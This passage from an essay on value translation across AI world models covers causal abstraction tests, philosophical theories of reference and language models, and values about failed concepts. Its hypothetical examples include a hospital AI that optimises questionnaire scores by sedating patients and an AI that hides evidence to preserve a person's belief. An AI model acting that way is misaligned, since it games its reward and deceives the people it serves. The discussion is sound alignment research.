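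In an earlier essay, *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Kosoy avoids translation by defining states through their observable consequences. Two states count as the same if the agent could not tell them apart whatever it did. Every world model predicts observations, so a reward defined on such states has a meaning in every model. The agent doesn't have to see the reward when it occurs. In one example, an agent pulls levers to make paperclips inside a closed box. Opening the shutter to look sets the machinery moving and ruins the paperclips, so the agent can check its methods occasionally but has to keep the shutter closed most of the time. Kosoy proves that for any reward of this kind, some experiment gives an unbiased estimate of it.

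This covers much of what Anna cares about, since someone could in principle go and find her friend, but it has trouble with what happens after she dies. If an agent receives the same signal forever after its death, every future without it counts as the same state and gets the same reward. Kosoy acknowledges this difficulty with the example of a bodyguard robot, which ought to be able to sacrifice itself to save the person it protects.

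### Testing a map by intervening

Causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly summarizes a detailed one, supplies a more general test for maps. Change something in the detailed model, let it run, and summarize the result. Then start again, summarize first, and make the corresponding change in the simple model. If the summary is correct, both routes end in the same place. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition as

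τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

where L is the detailed model, H is the simple one and i is an intervention. The function τ translates states, and ω translates interventions.

This test is useful because it includes interventions. A map that matched "Anna's friend is happy" with "cheerful letters arrive from him" might fit every ordinary month, but it would fail if someone forged a letter. An AI chooses among interventions when it plans, so it needs a map that stays correct under them.

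Geiger and colleagues illustrate the test with a small neural network that receives two pairs of numbers and answers yes if the numbers are equal in both pairs or in neither. The simple model has a variable for whether the first pair matches. In the network, one unit holds the first number minus the second, and its neighbor holds the second minus the first, with negative results replaced by zero. The two units are equal only if the numbers match, so the map translates equal units as "match". To test the map, we give the network two matching pairs, for which the answer is yes. We then overwrite the two units with 2 and 0, the values they would have if the first pair were 5 and 3. With its variable changed to "no match", the simple model answers no, and the network should too.

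That network was designed by hand. Trained networks usually spread a concept over many units that also carry other information. In a network trained on the same task, researchers found no set of units that passed the test directly, but they found the structure after rotating the space of activations (the numbers the units hold).

The way a model stores information can make a concept awkward to intervene on. Suppose one model records whether Anna's friend is ill and whether he is unemployed. A second records whether he is unemployed and whether the first model's two answers differ. You can work out either record from the other, but in the second model neither entry alone shows whether he is ill, and making him well means copying the employment entry into the other one. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) use an abstract example of this kind in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*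 They consider maps that read each concept from its own block of variables, and prove which changes of representation are safe for all such maps. A change is safe if it recodes the contents of a block or moves its variables elsewhere without mixing blocks. Any other change makes at least one such map fail, though a particular map may still work. A translation built for one AI may therefore stop working for its successor, even if both store the same information.

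### Maps that fit anything

If τ can be any function, passing the test means very little. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task counts as an abstraction of any network that performs the task. The assumptions are that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps, and that each layer keeps enough information to identify the input and can lead to every possible output. Roughly, a sufficiently powerful map can recover the input from the activations, run the algorithm itself, and produce new activations that make the network give the required answer.

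They also trained such maps. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and should name Juana as the recipient. The proposed algorithm contains a variable for the order in which the names appear. With a flexible map, the researchers could change that variable and get the answer the algorithm predicted 100 percent of the time, even in untrained models with random weights. On the task with matching pairs, they got the predicted answer more than 80 percent of the time in small random networks.

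Linear maps, which can do little more than rotate the activations, gave more believable results. During the training of a model with 410 million parameters, the linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's performance. The dilemma in the title is that researchers who allow only linear maps may miss concepts that a network stores in a more complicated way, but if they allow any map, a perfect fit is no evidence that the network uses the algorithm.

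Value translation has the same problem. Suppose researchers train a map from an AI's activations to Anna's variable for her friend's happiness, and it passes every test they try. The map may depend on the AI's own representation of his happiness. Or it may apply a crude theory of happiness learned from the training examples, using the activations only as a record of the input. An AI that maximized U through the second map would pursue the crude theory, regardless of what it understood about him.

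Requiring the maps to be linear reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) searched a language model for a feature that no competent English speaker has, one that makes a verb plural when the subject is a woman. They found it using a linear map. The model's activations differ between men and women along one direction, and pushing them along another direction changes "is" to "are". The map connected the two directions and passed the intervention test, even though there is no reason for the model to connect them.

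That feature was obviously absurd, but a second one looked plausible: a "carry the one" variable in a model that adds two-digit numbers with 99.1 percent accuracy. The map did well on tests of whether switching this variable off would change the answer to a problem like 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. But when the researchers deleted the part of the activations that the map linked to this variable, accuracy fell only to 98.8 percent. The model was probably adding some other way, although networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

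Testing a map on cases left out of its training is more informative. In the 2025 experiments, Sutter and colleagues found that a flexible map trained on one set of names did badly on a different set. Geiger and colleagues mainly emphasize this kind of generalization. They accept that every network implements every algorithm in a minimal sense, because even a contrived map gives someone control over the network. But they think a good explanation should also predict what the network will do with new inputs, which a map unrelated to how the network works probably wouldn't do. This requirement seems even more reasonable for values, since an AI's plans may bring about situations unlike those used to build the map.

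### Limits

De Blanc calls the 2011 method ad hoc and offers it as a starting point. It assumes that the two models are nearly isomorphic, meaning their states match up almost one to one. De Blanc expects this because both models describe the same reality, but models of the same reality need not resemble each other. A subway map and a geological map of New York describe the same city and have almost nothing in common. The villager of 1700 and a modern doctor both expect fevers near a marsh, but nothing in the doctor's model behaves much like her bad air. The method would still return a mapping between their models, and only a poor score would indicate that the match was bad.

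Several maps may also score equally well. Suppose the corridor has a sealed room with a lamp inside, and the agent can flip the lamp's switch but never see the light. Both models include the lamp. A map that matches "on" with "on" scores the same as one that matches "on" with "off", because the lamp affects no observation and the method ignores labels. An agent that wanted the lamp on could therefore want it off after the translation. Most latent variables have more connections to the rest of a model than this lamp does, which help rule out false matches. The risk is greatest for things that leave few traces, such as the happiness of a friend who never writes. Even when one map is clearly best, the search may not find it. Hill climbing got stuck at several solutions in the corridor, even though the two models have only nine squares in total.

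The computation also grows very quickly. The map needs an entry for every pair of old and new states, or 20 for the corridor. A model with 30 yes-or-no variables has about a billion states, so a map between two such models would have about 10¹⁸ entries. De Blanc acknowledges that the method is impractical for large models, and leaves others to find efficient maps between structured models and to handle a change of sensors or actions. Such a change matters particularly for Anna, because she and an AI would perceive different things and have different actions available, and the score compares two models only through the observations and actions they share.

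## What makes a concept refer to something in the world

De Blanc's method and Kosoy's construction both match states of one world model with states of another. A match is right only if the two states stand for the same thing. Philosophers use the term "reference" for the relation between a word or concept and what it stands for. They disagree about what creates this relation, and their theories imply different answers about what an AI's goal refers to.

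Two minds can refer to the same thing while thinking of it differently. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) borrows an example from the logician Gottlob Frege. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to the planet Venus, and someone could use both names for years without knowing that. So an AI's concept of wellbeing would not have to resemble Anna's to refer to the same thing.

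Suppose a hospital wants an AI to improve its patients' wellbeing. The AI's developers trained it on a lot of human writing, then rewarded it whenever patients gave high scores on a questionnaire. It now has an internal variable that rises and falls with how patients are doing, and it makes plans to raise that variable. The variable might refer to wellbeing, to questionnaire scores or to something else.

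### Descriptions

According to the description theory, a term refers to whatever fits the beliefs associated with it. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, gives the example of a detective who calls an unknown murderer Jack the Ripper. The detective believes one person did certain things, and the name refers to the person who did them. The fit need not be perfect, so if the detective is wrong about one of the murders, the name refers to whoever fits the beliefs best.

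On this theory, the hospital's AI has a goal about wellbeing if its beliefs about the variable fit wellbeing better than they fit anything else. This condition could easily fail. If the AI believes the variable is high in patients who sleep soundly, seldom complain and score well on the questionnaire, those beliefs might fit mild sedation better than wellbeing.

The theory has trouble with people who are badly informed. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine a student, Luke, who has read one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke's only substantial belief about Peano therefore fits Gödel. Yet when Luke repeats the sentence to a friend, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel.

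### Causal history

Saul Kripke argues in *Naming and Necessity* that a name gets its referent from its history. Somebody gives a thing a name, and other people then pick up the name from one another in a chain that leads back to the thing. Kripke requires that people who learn a name intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark doesn't meet this condition. Cappelen and Dever (2024) quote the condition in *Making AI Intelligible*, where they apply Kripke's theory to AI.

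Hilary Putnam made a similar case for words like "water". He imagined a planet called Twin Earth that looks exactly like ours, except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is made of something other than H₂O, which he called XYZ. Before anyone knew any chemistry, people on both planets would have had the same beliefs about what they called water. Even so, the word referred to H₂O here and to XYZ there, because those were the liquids that people had been using it for. Putnam also argued that speakers rely on experts. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still refers to beeches with the word "beech", and says something false by pointing at an elm and calling it one. (Kripke and Putnam often appear as joint authors of one causal theory, but Ian Hacking, a philosopher of science, treats their theories as very different and notes that Putnam came to prefer the label "historical" or "collective".)

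For the AI's goal to be about wellbeing on this theory, its concept must belong to a chain that leads back to wellbeing, and something must take the place of the intention Kripke requires. The AI learned the word "wellbeing" from people, so a chain exists, but it is less clear what the chain leads back to. Putnam required speakers to intend a word for the same kind of stuff that others use it for. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, point out that a science has to define "same" here, as chemistry does for liquids and biology for species. No science does this for wellbeing, so if people first applied the word to neighbors who were healthy, cheerful and respected, nobody can look up which of these features a new case has to share.

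A causal theory also needs some way to choose among the causes in a chain. When a patient recovers, feels better and ticks a higher box, the AI's reward goes up, and the recovery, the feeling and the tick are all causes of the change in the variable. Putnam later raised this objection to his own earlier view, and *Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025) concludes from it that only the speaker's intention can single out the right cause. Similarly, Yudkowsky's strawberry trainer knew she meant the berry and not the button, but nothing in the causal chain conveyed that to the AI.

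### Function

In teleosemantics, a state's function determines which of its causes it refers to. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, draw two conditions from such theories. First, the state has to carry information about something, as smoke carries information about fire. Second, evolution or learning has to have kept the state because it carried that information. Some neurons in the visual cortex represent edges because they fire when an edge is in view and evolution kept them for that reason. The second condition allows for error. A neuron that fires when there is no edge has failed at its function and misrepresents the scene, whereas smoke has no such function and so can't misrepresent anything. A state can even be wrong most of the time. Prey animals often react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm harms them much less than a missed predator.

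So the hospital's AI has a goal about wellbeing if training kept the variable because it carried information about wellbeing. But the training rewarded scores. As long as patients answered honestly, a variable that tracked wellbeing would have received the same reward as one that tracked scores, so the training history gives no reason to prefer either reading. If some patients ticked high boxes to please the nurse, a variable that tracked scores would have received more reward, and tracking scores would then be the variable's function.

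Coelho Mollo and Millière are more hopeful about reinforcement learning from human feedback. They argue that when raters reward truthful answers, success depends on how the world is, so training gives some of a model's internal states the function of representing the world. This is plausible where raters can check the answers. But raters reward what they believe is true, as in Lang and colleagues' example of the hidden error messages. On their theory, then, an AI has a goal about wellbeing only to the extent that its training could distinguish wellbeing from the appearance of wellbeing.

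### Two arguments that nothing settles reference

All three theories assume that there is a fact about what a concept refers to. Two famous arguments cast doubt on that. In the first, from *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagines a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. One of them says "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past.

1. The linguist's only evidence is what people say and do in different situations.
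2. "Gavagai" might mean a rabbit, an attached part of a rabbit, or a brief stage in a rabbit's life. Wherever there is one of these there are the others, so pointing can't separate them.
3. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. But the question uses the local expression for "the same", which also needs translating. If "gavagai" means a rabbit part, the linguist can translate that expression as "belongs to the same rabbit as", and every answer still fits.
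4. So translations that disagree about what the word refers to can fit all possible evidence equally well. Quine concluded that no further fact makes one of them correct.

World models raise the same difficulty. Two models can predict every news bulletin equally well but differ on whether the people in a distant region are safe. Someone could settle that case by going there, but Quine claims that some differences would remain even after every possible observation.

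Whether this indeterminacy of reference matters for values depends on how the possible referents differ. An AI that looked after rabbit stages would act the same as one that looked after rabbits. Quine's argument also treats predictions as the only constraint on a model, but requirements on the model's internal structure can rule out many of the alternatives.

Putnam's model-theoretic argument is more radical. Putnam argues that even if everything a person believes is true, this doesn't determine what her words refer to. Suppose a world has two people, Ben and Cho, and only Ben is well.

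1. On the ordinary interpretation, "Ben" refers to Ben, "Cho" refers to Cho, and "well" applies only to Ben. "Ben is well" is true and "Cho is well" is false.
2. Now reinterpret the words. Let "Ben" refer to Cho, let "Cho" refer to Ben, and let "well" apply only to Cho.
3. "Ben is well" is still true, because "Ben" now refers to Cho and "well" applies to her. "Cho is well" is still false. If we treat every other word in the same way, every sentence keeps its truth value.
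4. A swap like this is possible in any language and in any world with at least two things in it. The truth of a person's beliefs can't decide between the interpretations.
5. A philosopher might add a condition, such as "words refer to what causes people to use them". But that condition consists of words too, and we can reinterpret "causes" along with the rest. The condition is just more theory.

On the second interpretation, "well" applies only to the person who is not well. Even if an AI agreed with Anna on every sentence about who is well and who isn't, this argument would leave open whether the AI's word "well" stands for wellbeing or the lack of it.

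As Lewis states the argument, almost any world contains enough things to make almost any theory true under some interpretation, so a theory that passed every test could hardly be false. The mathematician M. H. A. Newman had made the central point in 1928. Sutter and colleagues' result about unrestricted maps is closely related.

### Lewis's reply and its weak point

Lewis first answers the argument's last step. If words refer to their causes, then a correct interpretation has to match words to their actual causes, and it isn't enough to make the sentence "words refer to their causes" come out true. This seems right, and it means that the argument doesn't rule out a causal or functional theory merely because someone has to state the theory in words.

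For this condition, Lewis favors an idea from the philosopher G. H. Merrill, that some things are more eligible to be referents than others because they correspond to real similarities and differences in nature. Lewis's own coffee, the ink in a sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe together make up an object of a sort, but a poor candidate for what a word means. Silver things form a more natural class than green things, and green things form a more natural class than "grue" things, which are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise. On this view, which other philosophers named reference magnetism, the correct interpretation is the best compromise between making people's beliefs true and giving their words natural referents.

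Lewis's condition would help with the hospital's AI. The property "wellbeing until training ends, and questionnaire scores after that" fits the whole training record, but it is unnatural in the way grue is, so the condition counts heavily against it. The AI's goal would be about wellbeing if wellbeing fitted the AI's beliefs well enough and was more natural than any rival that fitted about as well.

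Wellbeing may not be very natural, while the level of some chemical in the brain has much sharper boundaries in nature. If the chemical fitted the AI's beliefs nearly as well, the compromise between fit and naturalness could favor it, even though naturalness isn't why people care about wellbeing. Tim Button and Jared Warren raise a more general problem, discussed in the blog post *Access to reference magnets bitter pill* (2017). Even if nature has such boundaries, it is unclear how people could know where they are well enough to tell that a word has a single natural referent. Lewis can reply that a word may refer to something even if no one can prove it. That is a fair reply in philosophy, but it is little help to an engineer who has to check what an AI's variable stands for.

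It is also doubtful that Lewis held this theory of meaning. Schwarz argues in *Against magnetism* that there is no evidence Lewis ever endorsed it, and that Lewis's considered account of language gives good reasons to reject it. In *Putnam's Paradox* itself, Lewis says that he is discussing language only because Putnam does, and that he would rather begin with beliefs and desires.

### Whether a language model's words refer

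Philosophers have recently applied these theories to language models, which learn from text and may never have seen or touched anything they write about. Skeptics argue that such a model has only the forms of words, and that form alone cannot produce reference. Mandelkern and Linzen compare two ways of producing the sentence about Peano. It isn't about anyone if ants happen to trace it in the sand, but it is about Peano if Luke texts it, even though he knows almost nothing about the man. The difference is that Luke belongs to a speech community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. A model's training text has that history too, so lack of contact with the world doesn't by itself prevent the model's words from referring.

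Mandelkern and Linzen say that whether a model refers depends on whether it belongs to the speech community, which might require at least an implicit intention to use words as others do. They leave open whether models can have this intention, and don't claim to have proved that models refer. They also warn against demanding more of a model than of a child.

Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, argues that language models can refer without the intention Kripke required of speakers. Kripke required it to exclude people who put an existing name to a new use, such as someone who gives it to a pet aardvark. Developers build a model to continue the usage in its training text, and it can't choose to depart from that usage, so Koch thinks its design does what the intention does in people. Koch makes this claim for names and certain general terms. Green (2025), in *Large Language Models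 and the Varieties of Meaning*, considers the argument needlessly controversial and proposes that anyone who produces a sentence with sensitivity to its grammar uses real words with their usual meanings, even in a language they don't understand. Koch replies in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* that using real words requires intentions too, since a cough that sounds exactly like "go" isn't the word "go", even if the person coughing speaks good English. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* takes an intermediate position, denying that models belong to the human chain of communication but allowing that their designers' intentions can give their output meaning.

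Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) give the most thorough argument against meaning in language models in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. In one example, Sita sees a piece of sports equipment in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says that a bat is stuck there. Most people would judge that she said something false, so her intention must help to determine what her word meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models have no such intentions, partly because a model encodes "bat" as the same vector (list of numbers) in either sense. That is true only of the vector a model starts from. Coelho Mollo and Millière explain that models then compute representations that depend on the surrounding words, and Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, observes that models can tell Paris, France from Paris, Texas. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's better argument is that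 developers train models to predict text, so any intentions the models have may concern only text. But predicting text can require more than knowledge about text. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite a model that learned only from written records of moves in the board game Othello and developed an internal representation of the board.

Koch's argument seems good enough for names. It is harder to apply to "wellbeing", because a design that continues human usage also keeps whatever that usage leaves unsettled.

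### Words and goals

Even if a model's word "wellbeing" refers to wellbeing, the model's goal might not. Mandelkern and Linzen, like Koch, ask only what a model's words refer to and set aside whether the model itself refers to anything. Luke's case shows that someone's words can refer to one thing while their actions are directed at another. If Luke wanted to lay flowers on Peano's grave, and looked up where the man who proved incompleteness is buried, he would lay them on Gödel's.

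Suppose engineers on Earth build a robot to fill a tank with water, and someone moves it to Twin Earth overnight. By Putnam's reasoning, its word for water still refers to H₂O, but it will fill the tank with XYZ, because XYZ passes every test it has for water. Two machines with the same internal workings and the same inputs do the same thing, whatever their words refer to. So even if a machine's history determines what its words mean, it doesn't determine what the machine will bring about. In a related objection, Rhee argues that theories of borrowed reference leave out the internal organization through which reference could guide a model's behavior.

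Teleosemantics comes closer because it applies to internal states as well as words. But it also uses a state's history to determine what the state refers to, and a state whose function is to track wellbeing can do so badly in situations that never came up in training. The states may not match human concepts either. In a 2026 blog post about the published version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that training could give a model's states partly or wholly "alien" contents, which track features that matter for prediction or reward without dividing up the world as people do.

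Borrowed reference provides a standard of error. If the hospital AI's word "wellbeing" means what Anna's does, the AI is wrong when it says that its sedated patients are well, and a doctor can tell it so. Similarly, Luke would take his flowers to the other grave once he learned who proved what. An AI whose goal deferred to human usage in the same way would stop sedating people, but an AI whose goal was the variable could agree with the doctor that the patients were not well and continue to sedate them.

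## Values about things that are confused, mistaken or absent

Even an AI whose goal deferred to how people use a concept could not act on that goal if the concept referred to nothing. Some things people value don't exist, some are several things under one name, and some are impossible as people imagined them. An AI trying to help would have something different to work with in each case.

### How a concept can fail

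Wentworth asked what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts, given that ghosts don't exist. This confused some readers, so Demski gave a fuller version. Suppose that Mei, like almost everyone she knows, tries to keep the ghosts of her ancestors happy. She gives the ghosts as the reason people should be honest, work hard and not murder their relatives, but then she learns that there are no ghosts.

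In Newton's physics, a body's mass does not depend on its speed, and mass times velocity gives its momentum. In Einstein's physics, no single quantity has both properties, so Newtonian mass corresponds to two quantities. Rest mass is the same at every speed, but multiplying it by velocity gives the wrong momentum. Relativistic mass, which is total energy divided by the square of the speed of light, gives the right momentum but grows with speed. A probe with a rest mass of 1 kilogram has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms at six-tenths of the speed of light. The physicist Matt Strassler points out that even with relativistic mass, force does not in general equal mass times acceleration.

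In 1973 the philosopher Hartry Field argued that Newton's word "mass" partially referred to each of these quantities. On his account, a sentence about mass is true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and otherwise has no definite truth value. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Field's argument less sweeping than Quine's and Putnam's, since it applies only to some terms.

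Field's rule can be extended to values. Suppose someone wants a probe to have as much mass as possible. Adding lead without changing the probe's speed increases both its rest mass and its relativistic mass, so that is definitely an improvement. Speeding it up increases only its relativistic mass, and the wish doesn't determine whether that helps.

Depression may be a similar case. On the view Demski cites, it is a set of symptoms that feed one another rather than a single illness. A man who can't sleep is too tired to see his friends, and being alone makes him miserable and keeps him awake. If this is right, someone who wants less depression has to say how much each symptom counts. One drug might let patients sleep but leave them joyless, and another might do the reverse. A third might weaken the links, so that one symptom no longer brings on the others, without changing how patients feel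 today.

Finally, a value may require something that doesn't exist. Two sisters, one on Earth and one on Mars, want to light candles for their father at the same moment, and they mean the same moment absolutely, not just by some particular clock. According to special relativity, no such relation exists between distant events. Suppose the planets are 225 million kilometers (12.5 light-minutes) apart and at rest relative to each other, and the sisters light their candles at the same time by clocks on the two planets. By the clocks of a ship flying from Earth toward Mars at half the speed of light, the Martian candle was lit about seven minutes before the one on Earth. By the clocks of a ship flying the other way at the same speed, it was lit about seven minutes after. No law of physics makes one of these descriptions more correct than the others.

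### Why "no ghosts, no problem" fails

One might tell Mei that she has nothing to worry about, because if there are no ghosts, then no ghost is unhappy. A utility function that adds up the happiness of every ghost would total zero whatever anyone does, so her choices would depend only on her other values.

This works for someone who cared about ghosts as one thing among many, but Mei's other values depended on them. Much of honesty's value to her came from what it did for the ghosts, and that part disappears without ghosts in her world model. We can't tell from her past behavior how much she valued honesty for its own sake, because she had both reasons to tell the truth.

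The problem is worse if the lost value always took priority over the others. In a comment on Wei Dai's LessWrong essay *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012), a reader considers someone who put avoiding God's displeasure ahead of everything else. Her other preferences would almost never have affected what she did. Once her world model no longer includes God, she has to base every decision on those preferences, which she has had little practice in acting on.

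Demski describes three ways Mei might react. She could give up the explanations but keep the values, and still think lying is bad. She could give up every value she had explained through ghosts. She would then still value physical pleasure, beauty and some kinds of dancing, but have little regard for truth, family or life. Or she could be selective, and try to work out what she would have valued anyway and where the belief in ghosts had warped her.

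Demski argues that Mei may not trust her own future reaction, even if an AI could predict it and count the prediction as part of her values. She knows that she would eventually find some way to live without ghosts, but she has no confidence now that it would be a good one. Similarly, someone who expects to be grieving next month might ask a friend not to let her sell the house. Mei needs help with the philosophy as well as with getting what she wants, which Demski considers the essence of ontology mismatch.

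The sisters, by contrast, would probably laugh, set their clocks and light the candles. The disruption seems to depend less on how a concept fails than on how many other values rested on it. LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* gives a believer's loss of faith as a clear human example of an ontological crisis. Wei Dai considers it mild at most, since a world of gods, people and dumb matter is hardly different from the same world with zero gods. Mei's discovery is also mild by that measure, because it changes her world model only slightly. But a small change to the model can remove the reasons for most of what she values.

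### Giving the value to something else

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* recommends preserving as much of what we value as possible. By default, when something we value turns out to consist of something else, we should value the something else just as much. In its example, people value warmth for its own sake and want the world to be warm whether or not they can feel it. Scientists then tell them that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Picturing particles gives them no feeling of warmth, and some of them despair because there is "really" no heat. Arbital replies that human emotions respond automatically only to the picture of the world that people are born with, so a lack of feeling about particles doesn't show that heat is worthless. Anyone who concludes that there is no heat to care about is assuming that only things without parts can be valuable, which is not part of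 the physics.

A person can reject this without contradiction. Someone who stopped caring about warmth would be consistent, as would someone who cared about the motion of particles. Arbital asks people who are still confused which of the two they would rather become. It also suggests imagining that you had grown up knowing the truth, without anyone telling you to be upset about it. The sisters' wish passes this test easily, since children who learned relativity early would presumably want people to light candles at matching times on their own clocks.

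The rule is less helpful when a concept splits. In an example from Arbital, people had valued the heat of chili peppers and the heat of a fireplace as a single thing, "warmth". By default, both new concepts inherit the value, although learning how different they are might change how people feel about each. Even if both inherit it, the rule doesn't determine how much of the value each one gets, which someone would need to know to choose between a drug for sleep and a drug for joy.

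No arrangement of matter makes up the ghost of Mei's grandmother, so there is nothing to inherit the value. Arbital has a different recommendation for this case. People who once thought that heat was a fluid, and that this fluid made warmth good, should go back to how they felt about warmth before they had the theory, rather than look for the nearest real fluid. Arbital gives the same advice to someone who believed that "good" means "what God wants" and then lost the belief. Mei, then, should return to what she felt about lying and about her family before anyone explained these things through ghosts.

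There may be no "before" to go back to, since a child can learn about honesty and ghosts in the same lesson. Going back can also lose a great deal. Arbital notes that the belief that God gave all humans equal souls helped produce the movement against slavery. A person who set aside everything she had concluded from that belief might not come to oppose slavery without it. Arbital leaves open how much of people's explicit moral thinking a rescue should preserve.

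Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), found a substitute for something most people value, their own survival. Suppose surgeons transplant each half of a man's brain into a new body, and two people wake up with his memories and character. He can't be both, because they are different people, and there is no reason to say he is one rather than the other. So it seems that he no longer exists. But if only one transplant had worked, most people would say that he had survived, and a double success can hardly be as bad as death. Parfit concluded that the continuity of memories, intentions and character is what matters, rather than identity, and the man has that continuity with both people.

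This suggests asking what made the failed concept worth caring about. The sisters may have wanted to do something together for their father. People who want an end to depression mostly care about the misery and the lost years, which don't depend on depression being a single illness. For Mei's rules about honesty and murder, the answer might be loyalty to her family or the trust that people need to live together. But if she also simply wanted her grandmother to be happy now, Parfit's approach doesn't help, because her grandmother no longer exists.

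### Dropping the concept or carrying on with it

Moral error theorists have had to ask what to do after discovering a mistake about value in general. They think moral claims are meant to describe facts of a kind that doesn't exist, so every claim that something is wrong is false. *Limited Revisionism and Error Theory* sets out the options that the philosopher Richard Joyce gives someone who accepts this. An abolitionist stops using moral language, a conservationist keeps her false moral beliefs, and a revolutionary fictionalist speaks and acts as if morality were real while believing that it isn't. The paper defends another option, limited revisionism, which slightly changes the meaning of moral terms to remove the part responsible for the error.

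A slight revision is clearly the best of these for depression and for the candles. Doctors can go on saying "depression" and mean the cluster of symptoms, and the sisters can add "by our clocks". Mei would need too large a change to count as slight. She could stop mentioning her ancestors, but then she would lose her reasons for honesty. She could also become a fictionalist, pouring wine for her grandmother every New Year and asking what she would have thought, while knowing that nobody is listening. That might work quite well if her difficulty is motivation, but it can't show her which rules are worth keeping.

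Conservation becomes dangerous when an AI is involved. To protect Mei's belief in ghosts, the AI would have to keep evidence from her. It would be maintaining her estimated value even though the ghosts it refers to don't exist.

Wei Dai thinks people have so far avoided translating their values into a new world model at all. Dai's essay describes a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. A prankster replaces its world model with one based on particle physics. The robot's utility function takes coins and furniture as inputs, so it crashes when given particles. People who study physics avoid this problem because they never really replace their world model. They keep one that contains themselves, other people and various objects, and consult physics for particular problems.

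An engineer can think about mass as Newton did and switch to Einstein's formulas for a particle accelerator. A doctor can speak of depression and prescribe something for sleep, and the sisters can ignore relativity unless ships become fast enough for it to matter. Wei Dai observes that switching between models also lets people use physics without deciding exactly which patterns of particles are pain. But switching fails where the old model has no good answer. Wei Dai expects trouble in a future with many copies of one mind, or with merged minds. Switching already fails for Mei, because no science corrects her beliefs about how her ancestors feel.

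Wei Dai also thinks there may be no satisfactory translation. People dislike arbitrariness in morality, and their world models evolved haphazardly, so there may be no principled way to translate their values. Nihilism would then be a reasonable response. One commenter replies that there are too many solutions rather than none. If all we require is that the robot still collects change in an ordinary house, countless goals defined over particles would work. That seems right, but choosing among them would still be arbitrary.

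### Learning from one's own reactions

Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, treat a person's values as something she can investigate. Their example is a television showing a computer-generated object called a squirgle. No squirgle exists, but viewers can discover a scratch on it, predict that the scratch will still be there later, and be mistaken about it. The squirgle is "a thing" in the sense that a single consistent object is the most compact explanation of the pictures. Wentworth and Lorell argue that values are things in this sense too. In their analogy, the brain's reward signals correspond to the pictures on the screen, and a person's values are the consistent valuation that best explains those signals.

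On this account, values themselves are fictional, which is different from saying that people value fictional things. The account doesn't make Mei's ghost real, but it suggests how she might choose among Demski's three reactions. If she tells a lie after she has stopped believing in ghosts and feels as bad as ever, that is some evidence that honesty mattered to her independently of them. Similarly, someone unsure what she wanted from a cure for depression could notice how she feels about a patient who sleeps well but enjoys nothing. And if the sisters are just as moved when they light their candles at the same time only according to their clocks, the absolute moment probably never mattered to them.

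However, upbringing shapes these reactions. A commenter gives the example of a child who comes to find duty rewarding because all their friends believe in hard work. Mei's guilt may be left over from the ghost stories, in which case it would repeat the distortion she is trying to find. Wentworth and Lorell do allow for misleading signals. People know that drugs interfere with reward, so they can discount a drug rush as evidence about their values, although another commenter points out that some people just say the drug is great. Mei has no such common knowledge to help her judge whether her guilt is misleading.

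The account also assumes that a person's reward signals fit some consistent valuation well. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that this is an empirical claim, and it might be false. If it is, someone who denied having definite values would be right.

### Empty or only misdescribed

People had false beliefs about both ghosts and heat, though it has seemed obvious so far that ghosts don't exist, while heat exists and consists of moving particles. Whether a false belief is about nothing or is a mistake about something real depends on what makes a concept refer to something.

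Some philosophers, including Stich at one time, held that everyday psychology is so wrong about beliefs and desires that there are no such things. In *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich argues that this conclusion depends on a theory of reference. It follows on a strict description theory, but so does the nonexistence of almost everything else, since most theories contain some errors. It doesn't follow on a causal theory. William Lycan, who held such a theory, was willing to abandon much of what people say about beliefs and conclude only that they had been wrong about them. By the same reasoning, though, we might have to say that phlogiston exists. Chemists once thought that burning things gave off this substance, and perhaps they were just very wrong about oxygen.

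The examples in this section give different results in the same way.

| | If a concept must fit most of what people believe | If a concept keeps whatever people first applied it to |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestral ghosts | Refers to nothing | May refer to the dreams and noises that people took for ghosts |
| Newtonian mass | Fits neither quantity exactly | Refers to both, since they are almost equal at everyday speeds |
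| Depression | Refers to nothing, if a single illness was essential to the idea | Refers to the linked symptoms of the patients doctors first described |
| Absolute simultaneity | Refers to nothing | Refers to agreement between clocks that are at rest together |

An AI using a strict description theory would therefore discard most of these values as empty, and one using a causal theory might try to give Mei more dreams about her grandmother, neither of which she would want.

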